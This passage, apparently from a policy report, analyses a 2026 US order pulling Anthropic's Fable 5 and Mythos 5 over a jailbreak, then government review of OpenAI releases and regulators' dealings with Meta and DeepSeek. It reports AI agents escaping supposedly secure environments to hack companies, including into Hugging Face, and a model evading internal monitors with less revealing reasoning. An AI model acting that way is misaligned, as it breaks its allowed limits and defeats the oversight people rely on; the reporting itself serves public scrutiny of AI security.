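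Amazon's finding looks minor on the public evidence. Anthropic named the models it compared, so others could check at least part of its case. The government never showed what else the technique could do. The NSA may have had better evidence, and a cautious official with one day to decide could reasonably have been worried.

### The supply-chain-risk dispute

Many people suspected that the order was partly a punishment, because Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label, which no American business had received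 before, bars the military from using the models and bars contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was contesting the label in court. Sacks had also accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that suited it.

A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated to the June order. Some facts support this. The White House had led an effort to repair relations, and the administration had approved foreign access to Mythos only weeks earlier. The first warning came from Amazon, a major investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered.

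Other facts suggest hostility towards Anthropic. Jassy had warned Bessent about every leading lab, but the order named only Anthropic. An official said this was because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Administration sources also complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert they saw as a "radical Democrat", but the expert's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

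The old dispute probably did not cause the order, since the NSA had its own reasons for wanting one, but it may have made officials quicker to treat a technical disagreement as defiance. It also made the order less convincing to everybody else, because the government had published no evidence that would let them rule out a grudge as the motive.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no lab can build those, so the government had to settle for something less or keep the models offline indefinitely. By 18 June, Politico had reported work on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. The same day, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)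 wrote to Lutnick that the order raised important questions for American competitiveness and the wider AI industry.

The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. Fable 5 stayed offline, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026).

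Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, therefore came back four days before the government cleared Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. This makes sense if the main worry was who could use Mythos 5, because officials could approve its users by name. They could not do that for Fable 5, so they had to rely on its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which fits the condition Sacks had set publicly.

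### The new classifier

The new classifier detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Fewer than 1% of attempts with the reported technique still get through, and Anthropic says that what the model then reveals isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If the leaks were useful, even a 1% failure rate would matter, because somebody who tried 69 times would have an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But repeated attempts would be easier to spot, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to look for such patterns.

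In Anthropic's own tests, though, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Amazon reported finding with Fable 5. A blocked user might therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new classifier hardly changed what an attacker could learn. The classifier made people safer only if the jailbreak could also have revealed flaws that weaker models miss, which is what the two sides disagree about.

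Anthropic's safeguards did well when tested as a whole. Anthropic says CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, praised the old safeguards. If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of protections that the department had just treated as inadequate. This is awkward for the government, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap.

On 29 July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the labs, published an independent estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was well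 protected after the order, but it can't show that the order helped, because FAR.AI has no comparable result from before 12 June.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop. It listed debugging and secure coding as harmless uses that the classifiers should allow, yet the new classifier interrupted these tasks more often. Anthropic gave a figure for the attacks the classifier stopped but none for the extra interruptions, so nobody outside the company can compare the two.

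Anthropic loosened its filters within weeks. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which had played no part in the order, and reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Some users of Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Those users would then see fewer interventions than before the order, unless the June classifier had increased them to more than 2.5 times their earlier level.

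Customers had pressed for this change. Joseph Perla, whose company directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic had also said in June that it was starting cautiously and would ease the restrictions over time, so the end of government scrutiny does not fully explain the change.

The 60% figure measures interruptions, not successful attacks, so it can't show whether protection got weaker. To know whether the June fix lasted, somebody would have to run Amazon's test and reworded versions of it on Fable 5.1 and publish the results.

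Anthropic relaunched the same Fable 5 worldwide, so any protection the classifier gives reaches people everywhere. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost it for 19 days because of an American order about foreigners. They could still use Anthropic's other models. Fable 5 had already been sending many security questions to Opus 4.8, so people using it for defensive work lost less than the experts' letter might suggest. The partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost more, because they had to use something weaker for at least two weeks.

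### Four promises to the government

When the order ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It said they combined existing work with new proposals, and much of what they cover had begun before June. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023, did some of that earlier work. The Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on sharing information and responding to incidents dated 12 May 2026, a month before the order.

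| Commitment | Already under way before 12 June | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| Give the government early access to important new models | Nearly two years of testing with government partners, including tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Wider access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers |
| Share information quickly about jailbreaks and misuse | Plans for a government clearinghouse on software flaws in the 2 June executive order | Notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for officials to test, and early copies of threat reports |
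| Do joint research on AI security | Existing work on testing and evaluation | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power |
| Work towards a common industry standard | The Frontier Model Forum's brief on incidents | Tests, tools and advice that the government can apply to other labs |

None of the four commitments includes a deadline or a number, and the first three mostly concern private dealings between Anthropic and government agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept them. An early-access promise, for example, could mean that CAISI gets a model two months before launch or only two days before. Anthropic also promised to cooperate without accepting that the government was right. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the company still insisted its models had always been safe.

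Work on the common standard has made some progress, but much of it isn't public. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of leading AI models and decided not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #79*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test for dangerous hacking could help attackers. But if the whole framework stays secret, the public can't judge whether the next order follows it.

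Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said staff would monitor the main reporting channels day and night. This could stop a finding from going to the Treasury secretary before the company has dealt with it. It would not have done so in June, because Amazon had already told Anthropic by the time Jassy raised the matter.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and a co-author argued that labs listen to researchers but dispute the severity of what they find and set their own timetables for fixing it. Even an organisation with good contacts at the labs, they said, has no guarantee that the labs will act.

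### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

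A jailbreak gets points for four things. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

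Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous, but a jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores zero on capability gain because every security scanner already detects it.

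Under this rule, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would give Amazon's finding a CJS-0. If the technique opened the full abilities of Mythos, as Fox Business reported, the score could be near the top. The scale alone therefore could not have settled the dispute in June. It would at least have focused both sides on the same question, which testers can answer by experiment, rather than on whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously enough.

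The CNAS analysis, published while Fable 5 was still offline, proposed a similar scale that would also measure whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through a long task that the model carries out by itself. A jailbreak that survives a long task is more useful to an attacker, and Anthropic's four scores don't measure this separately. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then choose a response to match the risk. That would take the grading away from the company whose product is at stake. It would also have required someone in government to make the comparison with weaker models before the letter went out.

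By November, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system based on the one security teams use to score software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades a jailbreak on capability gain, scope and how easy it is to deploy, criteria that closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. That is quick progress for an industry standard, but it remains a proposal and does not oblige a government to wait for a score before acting.

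### What the order caused

The classifier is the change most likely to have come from the order, because hardly any customer would ask for a stricter filter on debugging. Anthropic can alter its safeguards quickly without government involvement. Two days after launch, it apologised for applying a safeguard without telling users and promised to make it visible (Willison, 2026), but users had complained about that safeguard.

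The order was probably also a major reason for the severity scale, which was part of the reported negotiations and which Anthropic announced on the day the restrictions ended. The industry was already working on how to report incidents, so a common scale might have appeared eventually, but the order gave several large companies a reason to want one soon. The order was less of a reason for the commitments to the government, because most of them extend existing work.

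The order may have affected access to Mythos most. Before June, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list that the government had approved. After the second letter, its partners needed an exemption to get the model back, and when the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access. If officials were mainly worried about foreign organisations getting Mythos, the order addressed that danger. But officials could probably have addressed it without taking Fable 5 from the public, since Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company when they asked.

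Another danger came to light within weeks. Hiscott and colleagues describe how AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. This did not require a customer to jailbreak a model. The June order restricted who could use Anthropic's models, so it offered no protection against what a lab's own agents might do during testing.

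## Does one order change how other labs release models?

The June letter named only Anthropic, but OpenAI was about to launch a model of similar strength. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to about 20 companies approved by the government. The order probably made OpenAI accept a more restricted launch than it wanted. Most other changes in how labs release models began before 12 June or followed later discoveries about what the models could do.

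### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

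The 30 days look like a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

The order says that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. This gives companies limited protection, because the clause covers only that section and left the Commerce Department's existing export-control powers alone. On the face of the order, Commerce could therefore force Fable 5 offline ten days later without violating it. The order also says that it gives nobody rights to enforce in court.

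In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the letter to Anthropic changed what "voluntary" meant, and calls the letter an implicit threat to every future frontier model. A company that refuses a request now knows that officials can take its best product off the market within a day.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, dates the change earlier. He said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Anthropic announced Mythos in April (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The record partly supports him. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The June letter then showed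 what could happen to a company that resisted.

### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic closed its models. Fear of a similar order therefore can't explain why the talks started.

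The order may explain the terms that OpenAI accepted. The company knew it might have to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or the launch to include only about 20 customers. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. News broke the next day that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

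OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Altman wrote on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

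During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI announced that night that it would release the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House denied clearing anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right that the executive order required no permission. But according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. The company had also put off a launch it wanted.

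The denial matters because a formal approval would have given other labs a decision to examine. If the government made no decision, there is no standard to publish and no ruling to appeal. Other labs can see that GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, but they can't tell what would have prevented its release.

### What OpenAI says it changed

Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the review but did not say what they were. The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026) adds that officials had tested the model and raised concerns. The best public record is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with the release. It describes the safeguards in detail and attributes several improvements to testing by OpenAI and outside testers.

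Most visibly, the cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8. OpenAI concedes that some blocked requests are harmless.

Much of the tenfold increase in blocking may come from OpenAI deciding to block more kinds of request, rather than from better detection. In a deliberately difficult test, the monitoring system caught 81% of the cyber material it should have flagged. The part that makes the final judgement did about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, the previous model.

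GPT-5.6 also has a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If that activity resembles a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer and a second check determines whether to block it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes this classifier as part of the June preview, so it did not result from the final two weeks of government testing. Officials could still have influenced it during the earlier talks.

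OpenAI measured how well the safeguards stopped one serious attack. Its automated search had found a universal jailbreak that let the model solve 83% of the tasks in a hacking test when nothing blocked it. That figure fell to 10% with the first version of the safeguards and to zero after further work. This before-and-after comparison covers only one attack, which OpenAI had found itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more success against GPT-5.6, finding universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones. The institute had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, so criminals might take longer to find these weaknesses.

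These results are hard to reconcile with the government's treatment of Anthropic. Commerce forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, yet the administration supported the release of GPT-5.6 after a close ally's testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had shown officials the model for weeks and accepted their limits, so its cooperation may have mattered as much as its safeguards. Other labs could reasonably conclude that they should talk to officials early. That would give the government more warning about new models, but it would not by itself make them harder to misuse.

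### The framework that nobody can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its unpublished AI framework on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, it went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other selected companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Participants could not scan or photograph the final copy, so they now rely largely on memory, Axios reported.

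People who attended the briefings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of government would review the models, and the companies would have to keep them in secure systems and log who used them.

The administration asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch, according to Fortune (2026). Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished product. But by then the company has usually planned its launch, so if testing found a serious fault, it would have to choose between an expensive delay and a quick patch. Smaller and open-source labs also worried that the scheme would favour large companies whose closed models looked "government-approved".

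A month later, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source told Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". This vagueness gives companies a reason to consult officials even about models they think fall outside the scheme. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

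### Releases from July to December

OpenAI slowed its next major release after its own tests produced alarming results. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a model called Astra. Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's risk scale, means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

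Organisations in one of OpenAI's vetted programmes got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reported included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. For everyone else, OpenAI limited cyber tasks by default. Users may have to review actions that the system flags in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while flagged tasks requested by a developer's own software stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

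The table compares these practices with what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing before the order.

| Practice | Before 12 June | GPT-5.6, June and July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access | CAISI tested GPT-5.5 on biology | A month of previews, then CAISI tests | Government among the first testers of the full cyber functions |
| Staged release | Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public | 13 days with about 20 approved companies | Vetted organisations first, paying customers due within days |
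| Testing before release | British testers tried to jailbreak Fable 5 | More than a month of attacks by four private teams | Release slowed to add safeguards and testing |
| Identity checks | Only vetted partners could use Mythos | Verified users get more help with cyber tasks | Full cyber functions only for selected testers |
| Default cyber limits | Fable 5 passed some security questions to a weaker model | About ten times more activity blocked | Flagged actions need review or stop |

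Every practice in the table existed in some form before the order. For example, OpenAI listed CAISI's biology evaluation in its April safety report on GPT-5.5. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The private teams attacking GPT-5.6 got access on 3 June, nine days before the letter to Anthropic.

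The practices changed mostly in how strict they were. Some of the stricter safeguards have lasted. OpenAI kept its July safeguards when it updated two of the GPT-5.6 models in August. Identity checks have let OpenAI loosen its limits for some people while tightening them for the public. Approved defenders can use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and a smaller group can use models trained specifically for security research, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

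OpenAI took some of its new precautions in response to hacking by AI agents that summer, and the order against Anthropic gave it little reason to take them. One of OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company responded with strict controls on training and testing, and strengthened them when it realised how capable Astra might be. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and at first restricted it even inside the company.

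Astra's safeguards seem to be stronger as well as stricter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it says Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to, and that its written reasoning is less likely to reveal the evasion. An outside review that focused on jailbreaks could miss this problem.

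There is much less evidence about the other labs. Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, with no reported government limits on either. Later that month, FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the order had prompted the whole industry to strengthen its safeguards, these two models should have been harder to break.

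The June order did not cause a lasting slowdown in model releases. By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new flagships that month. Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on 28 October. But labs also limit new models because they are short of computing power or still changing them, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of a safety concern.

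### Anthropic's delays and the NSA's request

Anthropic slowed down at the end of November. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue.

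Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The release pause is the more striking change, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. But Anthropic hasn't published a target for the filters, so outsiders can't tell when the pause should end.

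The training delay may have little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic fixes security problems during it, or if other labs follow. Amodei also proposed legislation in his essay, so Anthropic had a political reason to show that it would accept limits itself.

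A few days later, The New York Times reported that, in another informal request, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

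In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce the pause that the NSA wanted, though they may have agreed to more in private. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

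### Fear of the next order, or concern about capability?

If labs mainly feared another order, we would expect their practices to have changed after 12 June and to have closely followed what officials asked for. If they were mainly concerned about what their models could do, we would expect them to have started making changes before then, without being asked, and to have taken more care with more capable models.

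The terms of the GPT-5.6 launch best fit the explanation that OpenAI feared a similar order. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone and did not expect officials to approve each customer, but it agreed to that condition two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models. It also cited the model's greater capability as a reason for a phased release, but Altman's complaint about the lost public launch suggests that the company would not have chosen such a small preview.

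OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, so if capability alone determined how long OpenAI kept a model from the public, Astra should have had the longer preview. Instead, paying customers were due to get Astra within days but had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6. The obvious difference is that the government had asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. But the comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release and kept its most powerful cyber functions from the public.

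Concern about capability better explains the decisions to slow Astra and restrict it inside the company. OpenAI announced its concern the day after reaching its conclusion about Astra's capability, and no government request is publicly known. Anthropic's November delays also fit this explanation, since the June restrictions had ended five months earlier. So does Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in the spring, before any American lab had received such an order.

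The executive order itself could explain some of what looks like fear. GPT-5.6 went first to the government, then to partners officials had helped choose, and finally to the public. The order had set out that sequence on 2 June, before Commerce acted against Anthropic. OpenAI might well have followed it even if Commerce had not acted, though with more partners and less supervision. On this reading, the letter to Anthropic mainly weakened OpenAI's bargaining position.

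The two explanations are hard to separate because officials were also worried about capability. They restricted GPT-5.6 because they thought it was as strong as Mythos, and OpenAI complied. Meta and SpaceXAI may have avoided similar requests because their models were weaker. If so, their July releases fit either explanation.

The labs' response to the NSA suggests that any fear the June order created has limits. Both labs knew how quickly the government could act, and one had lost its best models for weeks, yet neither publicly agreed to stop its research. They may have judged that export controls threatened internal research less than products on sale. Clearer evidence would be a lab refusing a request from officials to hold back a finished model that it considered safe.

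## When do companies withdraw instead of changing the product?

A company that faces a foreign regulator can negotiate or withdraw the product from that country and keep offering it elsewhere. Meta held back AI products in Brazil and the European Union in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek removed its chatbot app from the Italian and South Korean app stores in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly leave the United States, so they have to negotiate when its government objects to a model.

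Under the model described earlier, a company leaves a market when even the cheapest way of complying would cost more than the market is worth to it. Meta's behaviour fits this fairly well, since it returned to both of its large markets. DeepSeek's is harder to explain, because it fixed its service for South Korea but not for Italy, which has a slightly larger population.

### Meta in Brazil

On 22 May 2024 Meta wrote on its Brazilian blog that it might use people's public posts and photos for generative AI, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). Users could object, but it took several clicks. On 2 July Brazil's data-protection authority, ANPD (2024), published a vote ordering the company to stop.

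According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the part of its privacy policy on AI training and stop using personal data for that purpose in all its products, including data about people who did not use them. As proof, the ANPD required the amended policy and a declaration signed by Meta's data-protection officer, an executive or a legal representative. Neither document would let the ANPD check independently that the training had stopped.

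The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, or about $8,900. *Meta training AI models on citizen data gets a hard não* (2024) compares this with Meta's net income of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2024. Meta earned enough to cover a day's fine in about six seconds, so the size of the fine can't explain why it obeyed.

Meta had much more than the fine to lose in Brazil. According to the ANPD, Facebook had about 102 million active users there. Meta also had a Brazilian subsidiary, which appears in Senacon's *Nota Técnica nº 25/2024* (2024), a consumer-protection document about scam advertisements. If Meta had defied the order, Brazilian courts could have targeted the subsidiary's money and staff.

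Meta called the order a "setback for innovation", according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*, and asked the ANPD to reconsider. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*, the ANPD refused on 10 July but gave the company more time to prove it had complied. A week later Meta suspended the generative AI tools it already offered in Brazil. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, which it launched that month in Argentina, Mexico and several other Latin American countries.

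The ANPD had stopped only the training, and its reported terms did not require Meta to withdraw any tools from Brazil. Meta's lawyers may have preferred to switch the tools off while they negotiated, particularly if the tools collected material Meta wanted for training. But the withdrawal also gave Brazilians a reason to blame the regulator for the missing tools.

The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, to offer a simpler objection form, and to exclude data from under-18s for now. It launched Meta AI in Brazil in October.

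A company of Meta's size could meet these conditions easily. Asking every Brazilian for consent would have been much worse for Meta, because most people would probably have ignored the question and Meta would have lost their data. Instead, it kept the right to train on adults' public posts unless they objected, which was most of what it had wanted in May. The withdrawal lasted less than three months, and Meta probably also used the delay to bargain.

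### Meta AI's late arrival in Europe

Meta planned to start similar training in Europe on 26 June 2024. On 14 June it paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in Europe. Meta said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being because, without local data, it could offer only a "second-rate experience". As in Brazil, the regulator had objected to the training, and Meta itself chose to withhold the assistant.

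The Irish request carried no penalty, but Meta had good reason to take it seriously. Fines under EU privacy law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $5.4 billion based on Meta's 2023 revenue. The Irish regulator had already fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring data to the United States. Nearly a quarter of Meta's revenue comes from Europe, so the company was unlikely to leave permanently.

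Meta AI reached 41 European countries in March 2025, nine months after the pause. The European version offered text chat but lacked some American features, such as image generation. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on data from its EU users. It therefore considered an assistant without local data good enough to release, which makes the earlier statement look partly like pressure on the regulator. Meta may also have changed its mind because each month of delay let more of its potential users get used to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

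Meta's training plan in Europe took longer to settle. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that a company could in principle rely on legitimate interest to train a model, which reduced Meta's legal risk. Meta then revised its plan, and in May 2025 the Irish regulator listed the improvements, including clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period and measures to remove identifying details from the data. A German court refused to block the plan, and Meta began training on 27 May, 11 months late. Meta kept its basic approach but, as in Brazil, made it easier for people to object.

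Meta also paused its training in Britain in June 2024, after the British regulator raised concerns, but it revived the plan in September and launched the assistant in October. Europeans waited five months longer than the British even though the EU is a much larger market, which suggests that market value did not determine how quickly Meta came back. A better explanation is that Britain has one data-protection regulator, whereas the Irish regulator had to win the support of its counterparts across the EU and had asked the European Data Protection Board for the December opinion.

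Commercial value may explain why Meta brought its assistant back to Europe but continued to withhold some of its free models. In September 2024 it released versions of Llama that could interpret images as well as text. They were free to download, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and it put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025. A free model earns nothing directly from Europeans, while an assistant helps to keep people on apps that sell advertising.

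### DeepSeek leaves the Italian app stores

DeepSeek had much less at stake in Italy. According to the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2025), the company offered its chatbot for free, ran no advertising campaigns in Italy and had no offices outside China.

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and gave it 20 days to explain what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, according to the Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority requests information from Deepseek* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that EU law did not apply to it and that it had already removed its app from the Italian stores. DeepSeek therefore withdrew the app in response to a letter asking questions, before the Garante issued its order on 30 January.

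The withdrawal was also partial. On the day of the order, Garante Privacy found that people who had already registered could still use DeepSeek through its website. DeepSeek said it had never entered the Italian market, but the AGCM later established that Italians had been able to reach the website since November 2023.

The Garante objected that the privacy policy was only in English, that DeepSeek stored data in China, and that it had no representative in the EU. It warned of criminal penalties and fines if DeepSeek disobeyed, but these deter a company much less when it has no staff or property in Italy. The order set no conditions for a return. It was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

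### DeepSeek's return in South Korea

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek's Chinese headquarters and sought the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. The PIPC soon found that DeepSeek was passing users' data to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

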